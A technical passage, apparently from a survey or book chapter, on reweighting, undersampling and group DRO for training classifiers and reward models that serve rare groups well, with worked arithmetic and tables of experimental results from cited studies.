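Giving rare examples more weight usually makes a model somewhat worse in the common context, and the average may not show it. Ionescu and Hernandez (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated 3,000 datasets in which a model had to predict an event that happened to 7–14% of people. Reweighting brought the two groups' rates of missed events closer together, but partly by making the model miss more events in the group where the event was more common. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and the pattern was the same for six kinds of classifier,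 from logistic regression to neural networks.

### Why weights fade in large networks

The examples so far assume that the model can't fit every training pair. Large neural networks often can, and fitting every pair is called interpolation. A network that ranks all the training pairs correctly has no training errors to reduce in one context by accepting more in another.

Training doesn't stop there, because the loss is never exactly zero. If the preferred answer leads by m points, the Bradley–Terry loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), which is very close to e^(−m) once the lead is large. Multiplying it by 49 gives

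49 × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − 3.89))

since the natural logarithm of 49 is 3.89. A rare pair with this weight therefore pushes the model as hard as a common pair whose lead is 3.89 points smaller. When typical leads are two or three points, that is a large difference. But the model can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its scores, and when leads have grown to 100 points, an extra 3.89 makes almost no difference to how the pairs compare.

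For linear models, this process is known to end at the max-margin solution when training uses gradient descent, the standard procedure. In that solution, the smallest lead in the training set is as large as possible for parameters of a given size. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2022) explains why weights don't affect this solution. A weight of 49 is equivalent to 49 copies of the pair, and copying a pair doesn't change the smallest lead.

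*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proved that the weights affect how fast a linear model approaches this solution but not the solution itself. The model approaches it slowly. The paper's bound on the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the bound. If the model can't fit every example, the weights do change the final model, as in the length example.

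These results also apply to reward models with a linear scoring layer on fixed features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, points out that training a reward model is logistic regression on differences in reward.

### What happened in experiments

Byrd and Lipton tested the idea on ordinary neural networks in 2018. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 photographs of each, weighting one animal's photographs up to 256 times as heavily as the other's. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, this effect had disappeared. Networks trained with different example weights gave the same labels about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point.

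They found the same with a language model trained to classify whether two sentences meant the same thing. Developers usually train such a model for three or four passes through the data, but with the most extreme weights the results took more than 100 passes to settle. In another test, they removed most of the photographs of one animal and used weights to try to compensate. The imbalance clearly affected the predictions, and the weights did not correct it.

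Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, showed how this harms a rare group. They used the celebrity photographs described earlier, in which very few blond people are men, and weighted the groups equally. The smallest network had an error rate of 25.6% on its worst group. As the network grew, average error fell, but worst-group error rose above 60%. The large networks labelled every blond man in the training set correctly but did badly on new ones.

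Undersampling worked much better. A large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the photographs had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small network trained on all the photographs with more weight on rare examples. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%.

Sagawa and colleagues explain the difference by counting how many examples the network must memorise under each rule. Suppose length predicts the judges' choice in all 98,000 common pairs and fails in all 2,000 rare ones, while content is right 90% of the time in both. A network that relies on length must memorise 2,000 exceptions, compared with 10,000 if it relies on content. Training favours solutions that memorise less, so the network uses length. After undersampling to 2,000 pairs from each context, length still has 2,000 exceptions but content has only 400, so the network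 uses content instead. Weighting or copying the rare pairs leaves the counts at 2,000 and 10,000.

Larger models can still help small groups. In *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) studied training that minimizes average loss, with every example weighted equally, on two groups that have the same kind of inputs but need different predictions. In a simplified neural network, making the model larger always improved predictions for the smaller group. A plain linear model could give the opposite result, and the researchers concluded that it was inadequate for understanding deep networks in this case. This is a reason for some caution about the linear proofs above, although Byrd and Lipton's experiments used real networks.

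### Ways to keep weights effective

Some remedies stop the leads from growing so large that the weights no longer matter. One is L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters. Byrd and Lipton found that it restored part of the effect of weighting. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and doesn't penalise large parameters, did not. The drawback of L2 regularisation is that the effect of a weight of 49 then depends on the strength of the penalty. Early stopping has a similar drawback, because the effect depends on when training ends.

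Another option is to change the loss. Wang and colleagues argue that weighting fails because the standard loss has an exponential tail. It falls so quickly as the lead grows that a small extra lead cancels any fixed weight. They used a loss that falls like 1/m, where m is the lead. In their experiments with photographs, all the networks fitted the training data perfectly, and weighting with the new loss gave up to 9% higher test accuracy than weighting with the standard one.

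However, the usual weights were too small for the new loss. In the setting that Wang and colleagues analysed, a group's influence on the final model grows only with the cube root of its weight. If one group is ten times as large as the other, the smaller group needs a weight of about 1,000 instead of 10. Using this loss in a reward model would have another drawback, because score differences would no longer be log-odds.

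*Importance Tempering* (Lu, Izzo and colleagues, 2022) keeps the exponential tail and multiplies the score inside the loss by a different factor for each group. If the factor for rare pairs is one half, they need twice the lead to reach the same loss, and that ratio persists however long training lasts. On a set of photographs where some classes were 100 times as common as others, the best version raised accuracy in the worst class from 21.5% to 57.2%. That version works only when the groups are the classes. In preference data, a context such as Polish isn't a class, so developers would have to use the other version, which reached only 25.9% in the same test.

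Lai and Muthukumar (2024), in *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators*, studied an adjustment that doesn't fade, which sets higher target scores for the minority instead of multiplying its loss. They derived upper and lower bounds on each group's error that match except for constant factors. Larger adjustments reduced the minority's error but also lowered average accuracy. In a simulation with 190 majority examples and 10 minority ones, worst-group error fell until the adjustment reached the ratio of the group sizes, 19 to 1; beyond that point, the majority had the higher error. Adding an L2 penalty changed only the constants in the bounds, though it did reduce worst-group error in the simulations.

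Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly refines these findings. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiment with photographs and again found an effect early in training, which L2 regularisation partly restored. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) models that early phase mathematically. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) looks for the best weights when developers retrain only a network's last layer and have more examples than parameters. Weights still matter in this case because a model that small usually can't fit every example. In the doctoral thesis *Contextures*, Zhai (2025) concludes more pessimistically that reweighting "usually do[es] not work as expected" when the data change between training and use.

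### Do weights fade in reward models?

Fading happens only when a model fits nearly all its training pairs and then keeps training. Most reward models don't get that far. According to *RewardBench 2*, developers commonly train them for a single pass over the data, although several recent projects had good results with two or more. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) used one pass. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a project to train reasoning models, compared one pass with longer training for a 72-billion-parameter reward model and got the best results with one pass.

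The report on *Command A* (2025), a language model for businesses, gives a reason to stop training reward models early. The developers' reward model memorised so much that its performance collapsed on a second pass over the same data. They therefore trained it in two stages on different data, first on about four million lower-quality pairs and then on about 350,000 better ones.

In a single pass, every pair is new when training reaches it, so the model can't have memorised it. Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models, described earlier, ranked 65% to 72% of unseen pairs correctly after one pass. A model that still gets about a third of new pairs wrong is far from the point where weights stop having an effect. Typical leads are only a few points, so an extra 3.89 is a large increase.

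Two or three passes are also far fewer than the 100 or more in Byrd and Lipton's experiment with a language model. But that model was much smaller than today's, and the collapse in *Command A* suggests that a modern reward model can memorise its data quickly. No one seems to have directly measured how fast the effect of example weights fades in reward models.

The choice between weighting and oversampling matters more when training lasts only one pass. If developers repeat each rare pair 49 times, the model makes 49 passes over the rare context during its single pass over the common one. It could memorise the rare pairs long before training ends, and the repeats would stop teaching it anything general. A weight of 49 avoids the repetition but makes each rare pair's single update much larger and noisier. A moderate weight or a few repeats would be less risky.

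Some developers also use soft labels, which give a target probability instead of a definite winner. *Command A* used a target of 0.999 for the most reliable pairs. The loss for such a pair is lowest when the preferred answer leads by 6.9 points, so training doesn't keep increasing the lead indefinitely. But if the model could match every target exactly, the weights would again have no effect, because fitting one pair wouldn't worsen the fit to another.

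### A test on a generative reward model

Su and colleagues ran one of the few direct tests of reweighting in a reward model. In October 2026, they trained a generative reward model to imitate three specialists, one each for mathematics, code and safety. Each domain supplied the same number of prompts, but the loss was an average over tokens (words or parts of words), and the model wrote much longer critiques for mathematics. As a result, mathematics had 63.28% of the tokens, code 21.96% and safety 14.76%.

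To correct this, Su and colleagues multiplied each domain's training signal by its target share divided by its share of the tokens. With a target of one third each, the factors average about 0.53 for mathematics, 1.52 for code and 2.26 for safety. These weights are mild, and the formula above gives an effective sample size that is still about 70% of the number of tokens.

They then trained the model again without the weights. The table gives average accuracy over four benchmarks in each domain.

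| | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 63.28% | 21.96% | 14.76% | |
| With reweighting | 86.02% | 73.85% | 78.60% | 79.49% |
| Without reweighting | 86.11% | 70.42% | 76.13% | 77.55% |

Removing the weights lowered performance by 3.43 points in code and 2.48 in safety. Mathematics gained only 0.09 points, although its share of the training signal nearly doubled.

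The result for code depends heavily on one small benchmark. Removing the weights lowered accuracy on the code part of JudgeBench by 9.59 points, but that part has only 73 questions, so the drop amounts to seven answers. The scores with and without the weights each have a margin of error of about 11 points. On the largest code benchmark, with 8,866 examples, removing the weights made almost no difference (+0.15 points). Without JudgeBench, the average loss in code would have been 1.4 points. The safety results are more consistent, with accuracy falling on all four benchmarks by 0.94 to 6.22 points. But the comparison appears to rest on one training run with the weights and one without, so some of the difference may be chance.

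The conditions also favoured reweighting. None of the domains was rare, and each had about 25,000 preference pairs, so the weights didn't have to give a few examples a large influence. The model also wrote new critiques throughout training, so it had no fixed set of critiques to memorise. In the Nvidia data, by contrast, a rare context like Polish has only about 180 pairs out of more than 40,000. Giving those pairs as much total influence as all the others combined would require a weight of over 200 on each, which would reduce the effective sample size to about 720.

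## Does training for the worst group help?

Training for the worst group can raise worst-group accuracy by more than 40 percentage points while average accuracy falls by two. But it works reliably only if the network doesn't fit every training example. Balancing the groups often works nearly as well. The standard method is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which gives more weight during training to groups with higher loss. Developers have to label the groups, but they don't have to guess how much extra weight a rare context needs.

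### The objective and the algorithm

In average training, each group counts in proportion to its share of the data. Group DRO ignores the shares and minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimise the largest of L₁, L₂, …, Lₖ

An equivalent form uses adjustable weights λ, which are never negative and sum to one:

choose the model to minimise, and the weights to maximise, λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + … + λₖLₖ

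For any given model, this sum is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss, so both forms have the same solution. The second form is a game in which one player chooses the model to minimize the weighted loss and an opponent chooses the weights to maximize it.

An earlier algorithm trained only on the worst group at each step, which could make training unstable. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced what is now the standard algorithm, which moves the weights gradually:

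1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Pick a group at random, with equal chances for all, and draw an example from it.
3. Multiply the group's weight by e^(step size × loss on the example).
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
5. Update the model on the example, multiplying the gradient by the group's new weight.

In practice, each update uses a batch of examples. Suppose a batch covers three groups with losses of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, and the step size is 1.

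| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Old weight | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Old weight × e^loss | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| New weight | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

If the losses stayed the same for five updates, group 3 would have 88% of the weight. Normally its loss falls as its weight grows, and the weights settle once the groups that still have weight have the same loss. A smaller step size changes the weights more gradually. At 0.1, the value Idrissi and colleagues used, the first update gives weights of only 0.33, 0.33 and 0.35.

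The weights add less than 5% to training time. For convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the algorithm's error after T steps is at most proportional to 1/√T. This bound also grows with the number of groups, so ten times as many groups require at least 100 times as many steps for the same guarantee.

In the earlier example of a small model that can rank answers by length or by content, group DRO selects content without any tuning, because content has higher worst-group accuracy (85% against 20%). But group DRO can't resolve a real conflict between contexts. In the example with a single length parameter, it leaves the model at chance in both contexts, as equal fixed weights do.

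Fixed weights can always match group DRO when the loss is convex, although developers would have to know which weights to use. Neural networks don't have convex losses, and Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two training examples. A compromise model has a worst loss of 0.6 across the two examples, but every choice of fixed weights leads to a model whose worst loss is 1.0.

### Group DRO with weak and strong regularisation

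Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets in which a shortcut works for most examples. Waterbirds contains 4,795 training images of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, and the smallest group is 56 waterbirds on land. In CelebA, the set of celebrity photographs described earlier, the smallest group is blond men. In MultiNLI, a language model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction, and only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs contain such a word and have a second sentence that follows from the first.

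The table compares average training with group DRO on test data.

| Dataset and setting | Average accuracy, average training | Average accuracy, group DRO | Worst group, average training | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong L2 penalty | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
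| CelebA, standard | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong L2 penalty | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI. Training accuracy was at least 99% even in the worst group. When every group's training loss is close to zero, the largest one is too, so a model that is best on average is also best for the worst group. The group weights also stop changing, because each update multiplies them by roughly e⁰, or 1. The remaining problem is a failure to generalise, as in the earlier experiments with equally weighted groups. Sagawa and colleagues describe Waterbirds in the same way, although group DRO was 17 points ahead there.

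Strong regularisation prevents this perfect fit. Sagawa and colleagues raised the L2 penalty to between 1,000 and 10,000 times its usual value, or stopped training after one pass through the image data and three through the sentence data. When the network was trained on average loss, this lowered accuracy on the rare groups, because a network that can't fit everything loses accuracy where there are few examples. With group DRO, the network fitted the rare groups too, and the improvement carried over to new examples. On CelebA with a strong penalty, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 93.4% on training data and 86.7% on test data.

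The right kind of regularisation depends on the model. A stronger L2 penalty didn't help the language model on MultiNLI, but early stopping did. Developers usually train reward models for a single pass over the data, which resembles early stopping, so group DRO may work for reward models without further regularisation.

Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, propose adding random noise to the gradients instead. Their theory builds on differential privacy, a guarantee that no single training example can change the result much. The guarantee is stricter for smaller values of its parameter ε. In its simplest form, it limits the expected difference between training and test accuracy to (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is 5 points at ε = 0.1 but 46 points at ε = 1. For group robustness, they dropped the formal guarantee and kept the noise, and their results were competitive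 with the best existing methods on five datasets.

### Adjusting for group size

Even with regularisation, small groups generalise worse. In the Waterbirds model with a strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test data in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add a term to each group's loss that depends on its number of training examples n:

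adjusted loss = training loss + C/√n

Developers choose C by trying several values on validation data. At C = 2, the best value for Waterbirds, the adjustment is 0.27 for the group of 56 examples and 0.03 for the largest group, which has 3,498. The small group's training loss must therefore be 0.23 lower before the algorithm treats the two as equal. If training minimized average loss instead, the adjustment would have no effect, because adding a constant to the loss doesn't change which model is best.

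The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where even the smallest group has over a thousand examples, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points and average accuracy hardly changed. When C was set too high, at 4, small groups in Waterbirds did better but large ones did worse.

### How much do adaptive weights add?

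Drawing examples from each group equally often gives most of the benefit of group DRO. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned and compared both methods, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was still 3.4 points higher on Waterbirds, 5.6 on CelebA and 12.9 on MultiNLI.

In the comparison described earlier, Idrissi and colleagues used a wider search and added CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the last row calculated from their results.

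| Dataset | Average training | Balanced sampling | Undersampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 69.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 72.0% | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| Mean | 73.5% | 78.4% | 78.8% | 80.5% |
| Mean without MultiNLI | 75.5% | 81.3% | 82.2% | 81.3% |

Group DRO beats average training by a mean of 7.0 points, and balanced sampling beats it by 4.9. The 2.1-point difference comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets together, group DRO and balanced sampling are level, and undersampling is slightly ahead. Undersampling also takes 5 minutes per pass through the data instead of 39, and it loses 1.5 points without strong regularisation, compared with 10.3 for group DRO.

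The wider search also shrank group DRO's lead over average training. Between Sagawa and colleagues' tuned comparison and Idrissi and colleagues' results, the lead fell from 27.7 to 1.6 points on Waterbirds and from 41.1 to 7.2 on CelebA, mainly because average training did much better. Only the lead on MultiNLI stayed about the same, at 11.3 and 10.4 points.

Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI is different because its shortcut applies to few examples. Most sentence pairs contain no negation word, so the model has to learn proper features anyway. Undersampling to six equal groups removes the shortcut but leaves only about 9,000 of the 206,175 pairs. Group DRO keeps all the data and can reweight the groups only as much as needed. Preference data may often be similar, with a few hundred unusual pairs and tens of thousands of others worth keeping.

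*Change is Hard*, a larger comparison, also found little difference between group DRO and balancing. It tested 20 methods on 12 datasets without using group labels, so methods such as group DRO treated each class as a group. Mean worst-group accuracy was 59.9% for average training, 64.3% for balanced sampling and 64.5% for group DRO. One chest X-ray dataset, where group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.7%, accounts for 60% of its mean gain over average training. Group DRO did worse than average training on five of the 12 datasets.

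The type of problem mattered more than the choice of method. Existing methods helped with shortcuts and rare classes, but hardly at all when some kinds of input were less common. When a kind of input was absent from the training data, they did slightly worse than training for average performance. A rare language in preference data most resembles the case of less common inputs. However, group DRO performs much better when it has group labels, so these figures probably understate what it can do for labelled contexts.

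### When a noisy group captures the weights

Group DRO compares groups by their raw loss, so it can't distinguish a neglected group from one that no model could predict well. Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, showed this with three groups of 450, 450 and 100 examples that all followed the same simple rule. They flipped 20% of the training labels in the first group. Even a perfect model has a loss of 0.50 on that group, while its loss on the other two can approach zero, so Group DRO ended up training on the noisy group alone.

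Preference data could produce the same effect. Suppose judges split 60 to 40 on short stories and 95 to 5 on medical questions. The lowest possible losses are then 0.67 and 0.20, as calculated earlier. Group DRO could let the loss on medical questions rise to 0.67 before giving them any weight, and a loss that high is hardly better than scoring all responses the same.

Value functions have this problem too. In the earlier example, a value function limited to one prediction for all tasks predicted 0.35 when common and rare tasks had equal influence. Suppose every reward is either 1 or 0, and common tasks succeed 60% of the time and the rare task 10%. With squared error, group DRO raises the prediction to 0.5, because rewards vary more on the common tasks, which gives them a higher unavoidable loss (0.24 against 0.09). That prediction is 0.1 too low for the common tasks and 0.4 too high for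 the rare one, so training for the worst group has favoured the common tasks.

One repair is to subtract each group's lowest achievable loss from its actual loss and minimise the largest gap, which is the measure of neglect defined earlier. In the value function example, this gives 0.35 again. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to patients who have had different medical tests. Some combinations of tests reveal less about the outcome than others, so the lowest achievable loss differs between groups.

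To estimate the achievable loss, they train models on one group's data and measure the loss on patients held out from training. They choose the type of model by a second round of cross-validation inside the training data, because choosing and testing on the same patients would make the estimate too optimistic. They then subtract a margin for sampling error, which is larger for small groups. This makes a small group's gap look bigger and tends to give the group more weight, much as C/√n does. If all the estimates are wrong by the same amount, the solution doesn't change.

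In the best case, Konti and colleagues report worst-group loss 79% lower than with earlier methods. Their method also shares information between groups, so the subtraction explains only part of the improvement. For a reward model, the estimates would have to come from specialists, which are a poor standard of comparison in rare contexts, as explained earlier.

Piratla and colleagues' own method needs no such estimates. At each step, it gives more weight to groups whose gradients would lower the average loss across all groups, counting each group equally. Training on a noisy group does little for the others, so that group gets little weight despite its high loss. In the experiment with flipped labels, the worst group's test loss was 0.25 with this method and 0.35 with group DRO. But a context whose preferences conflict with those of all the others would also get little weight, however poorly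 the model performed on it.

*Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that an efficient algorithm can train a single artificial neuron for the worst group even when the label errors follow no pattern. When the groups are weighted in the way that is worst for the best possible neuron, the trained neuron's loss is guaranteed to stay within a constant factor of the best neuron's worst-group loss. If one group is very noisy, that worst-group loss is high, so the other groups' loss can also be high under this guarantee.

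### Groups that are too small or too broad

Group DRO can give a few examples a lot of influence. In another of Piratla and colleagues' experiments, three groups had 499, 499 and 2 examples, and each needed a slightly different rule. The best compromise was the second group's rule. Group DRO divided its weight equally between the first and third groups and reached a worst-group test loss of 0.77. Piratla and colleagues' own method trained mostly on the second group and reached 0.59.

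Broad groups have the opposite problem, because a failure on a small part of a group barely changes the average loss that group DRO uses to weight it. In the Nvidia preference data, Polish makes up about 2% of the multilingual pairs. If the loss is 1.0 on Polish and 0.4 on the other languages, the multilingual group's loss is 0.41, so the failure on Polish adds almost nothing to the group's weight. Any extra weight would also go mostly to Chinese and other larger languages.

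A group's make-up can also change after training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested this on CelebA by shifting the examples within the minority group. On the original data, an earlier method called PDE had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than the paper's own method, but it dropped by about 34.7% after the shift. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) proposes preparing for such shifts by also training for the worst plausible version of each group. Over ten runs, worst-group accuracy was 8% with training for the average, 56% with group DRO and 61% with the proposed method. The proposed method's results varied by about six points between runs, so its advantage over group DRO is uncertain.

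Training for the worst group can help even when the group labels are imperfect. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment, replacing the label for men and women with one for wearing lipstick and four irrelevant ones, such as glasses. Together with hair colour, these made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% with training for the average. Dividing the data too finely may therefore be better than dividing it too broadly, provided the model is regularised enough not to memorise the smallest groups.

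### STaR-DRO

In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) tested group DRO on larger language models and found that it often hurt performance. The models labelled messages between patients and clinicians, with labels such as "gives information" or "shares a decision", and quoted the words that supported each label. The most common of the nine main labels had 930 annotations and the rarest had 26. The table shows F1 scores for the main labels. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the true labels it finds.

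| Llama model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Group DRO | STaR-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 79.24 | 80.02 | 81.47 |
| 8 billion | 78.61 | 76.94 | 79.77 |
| 3 billion | 78.85 | 76.74 | 79.98 |
| 1 billion | 77.86 | 75.91 | 77.78 |

Group DRO lowered the score by an average of 1.91 points for the three smaller models. Fodeh and colleagues attribute the drop to noisy weights, since a batch may contain only one or two examples of a group, or none. They also point out that because the weights sum to one, giving more weight to hard groups means taking it away from easy ones.

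STaR-DRO changes the algorithm in four ways. It tracks a running average of each group's loss instead of using the latest batch. It divides these averages by the mean loss of the groups in the batch, so that high losses early in training don't dominate. Its update can set a group's weight to exactly zero. Finally, it turns the weights into multipliers with a fixed upper limit. Groups with more than an equal share of the weight get a multiplier above 1, and all others stay at 1.

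Without the limit on the multipliers, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.55 points below ordinary fine-tuning instead of 1.13 above. Regularisation mattered here too, as increasing the penalty on large parameters tenfold lowered the validation loss in all nine groups.

STaR-DRO and group DRO helped rare groups about equally. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the mean validation loss on rare groups was 0.313 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.286 with either method. STaR-DRO's advantage came from the frequent groups, where its loss was 0.309 compared with 0.332 for group DRO. Under ordinary fine-tuning, the frequent groups had a higher loss (0.358) than the rare ones, so a method that targets high losses will not necessarily target rare contexts.

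### The cost in average accuracy

In Sagawa and colleagues' tuned comparison, group DRO lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points on Waterbirds, 2.0 on CelebA and 1.4 on MultiNLI. Balanced sampling lowered it by 1.9, 2.0 and 1.6 points, so on CelebA and MultiNLI group DRO's adaptive weights caused almost no additional loss. The main comparisons by Idrissi and colleagues and in *Change is Hard* cover only worst-group accuracy, so it is unclear how much average accuracy was lost in achieving those gains.

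These percentages don't show how many people or prompts each change affects. The smallest group in Waterbirds makes up 1.2% of the training data, or about 12 of every 1,000 images. Raising its accuracy by 27.7 points corrects about three of those 12. The 3.5-point fall in average accuracy means 35 more errors per 1,000 images overall, so the other groups must have about 38 more. That trade-off makes sense if errors in the rare group are much more harmful, as they might be for questions about medication doses, but not if all errors matter equally.

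Training for the worst group doesn't always lower average accuracy. In the ten runs that compared average training with group DRO and a method for shifting groups, average accuracy was 55% with average training and 70% with group DRO. Average training is hard to beat by that much on test data with the same mixture of groups as the training data, so the neglected groups were presumably more common in the test data. A reward model could face the same shift if, for example, an assistant gained many more Polish users after its release.

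## Does worst-group training work for human preferences?

Worst-group training has helped the worst-served group in several small experiments with preference data. Most of these experiments used simulated preferences, though, and in the most recent comparison the average gain was less than half a percentage point. When groups want different things, helping the worst-off group can also make everyone else worse off, so it may not be the right goal.

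### The reward inside direct preference optimisation

Ramesh and colleagues built their method, GR-DPO, on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In ordinary RLHF, the assistant learns to earn high rewards while staying close to the model it started from, and a number β sets how strongly training penalises moving away. For any reward r, the best possible assistant has an exact formula:

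new probability of a response = starting probability × e^(r/β) / Z

Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

r = β ln(new probability / starting probability) + β ln Z

Any assistant therefore implies a reward for each response. Both responses in a pair have the same Z, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards, which can then go into the Bradley–Terry loss. Suppose β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the Polish answer and halves that of the English one. The implied rewards then differ by ln 2 − ln ½ = 1.39, which corresponds to an 80% probability that a judge prefers the Polish answer.

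GR-DPO calculates this loss for each group, with a description of the group in the prompt, and uses group DRO to minimise the largest one. (Ramesh and colleagues abbreviate their framework GRPO, but that name usually refers to an unrelated reinforcement learning method, group relative policy optimisation.)

A variant called GR-IPO replaces the loss with a squared error. DPO can always lower its loss by widening the gap between two responses, whereas the squared error gives the gap a finite target.

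Ramesh and colleagues concede that training only for the worst group might be "overly conservative", so they also propose a mixture:

objective = (1 − χ) × average loss + χ × worst-group loss

If five groups count equally in the average and χ = 0.5, each group gets between 10% and 60% of the weight. They leave open how to choose χ.

### Simulated groups

Ramesh and colleagues first tested the method on 300 simulated preference pairs from two groups. The groups' ideal parameters were (1, 3, 1, 3) and (3, 1, 3, 1), but the model had only one set of four parameters, so it could not match both. In three settings, they compared worst-group training with ordinary training and with importance weighting by group size.

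When two groups were equally hard to learn but one had 20% of the data and the other 80%, importance weighting did nearly as well as worst-group training. When the groups were the same size but one was harder, importance weighting had no effect because it gave both groups equal weight, while worst-group training still lowered the highest loss. The advantage of worst-group training was clearest when the groups differed in both size and difficulty.

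GR-IPO was less reliable in a variation where the features of a response didn't depend on the group. When one group was harder, GR-IPO lowered the worst group's loss but chose worse actions for the worst-served group than ordinary training did. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. GR-DPO chose the best actions of any method in the same tests.

### Five countries

To test on real opinions, Ramesh and colleagues used GlobalOpinionQA, which has 2,554 multiple-choice survey questions and the percentage of people in each country who chose each answer. They took 712 examples from Japan, 572 from Nigeria, 570 from Egypt, 376 from India and 309 from China. The prompt named the country, and the most popular answer there counted as the winner and another answer, chosen at random, as the loser.

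Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, was trained five times with GR-IPO and five times with ordinary IPO. The models trained with GR-IPO had lower loss and higher accuracy in their worst group than the others, and their losses differed less between groups.

The evidence is limited because only a tenth of the data was used for testing, or about 31 questions for China and 71 for Japan. At 70% accuracy, a single test of that size has a margin of error of 16 points for China and 11 for Japan. Besides their objectives, the two methods also differed in when they lowered the learning rate. GR-IPO lowered it when the worst group stopped improving, while the ordinary version lowered it when the average stopped improving. The earlier results on model selection showed that monitoring the worst group can help even without changing the training objective.

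Groups 2 and 5 did worst, but Ramesh and colleagues do not say which countries these were. If the numbering follows the order in which they twice list the countries (Nigeria, Egypt, India, China, Japan), groups 2 and 5 were Egypt and Japan. If it is alphabetical, they were Egypt and Nigeria. Either way, the two countries with the least data did better than both of these groups.

A shortage of examples therefore doesn't explain which countries did worst. Groups 2 and 5 were behind before preference training began, and Ramesh and colleagues conclude that Gemma itself performed poorly on them. Importance weighting by group size would have moved weight towards China and India, away from the groups that did worst. GR-IPO moved weight towards groups 2 and 5 because it adjusts weights according to each group's loss.

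### One reward model for each group

*MaxMin-RLHF* keeps separate reward models and doesn't need group labels. Its procedure has four steps:

1. Start with one reward model for each of a chosen number of groups.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on its own annotators' pairs, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups stop changing.
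4. Train the assistant by repeatedly finding the group with the lowest average reward and updating the assistant to raise it.

All 60 simulated users, drawn from two groups, were in the right group after four rounds. The table gives win rates against the original model in the GPT-4 test described earlier, this time including MaxMin-RLHF. The second group is the smaller one in the 10:1 column.

| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF (first / second group) | One reward model, 1:1 | One reward model, 10:1 |
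|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| P2 | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| P3 | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF scored 10 to 15 points higher for the second group than the 10:1 column. However, its reward models seem to have been trained on equal numbers of users from each group, so the 1:1 column is the fairer comparison. Compared with that column, MaxMin-RLHF scored two to eight points higher for the second group and one or two points higher for the first. These differences are small for a test with 50 prompts, although all six favour MaxMin-RLHF.

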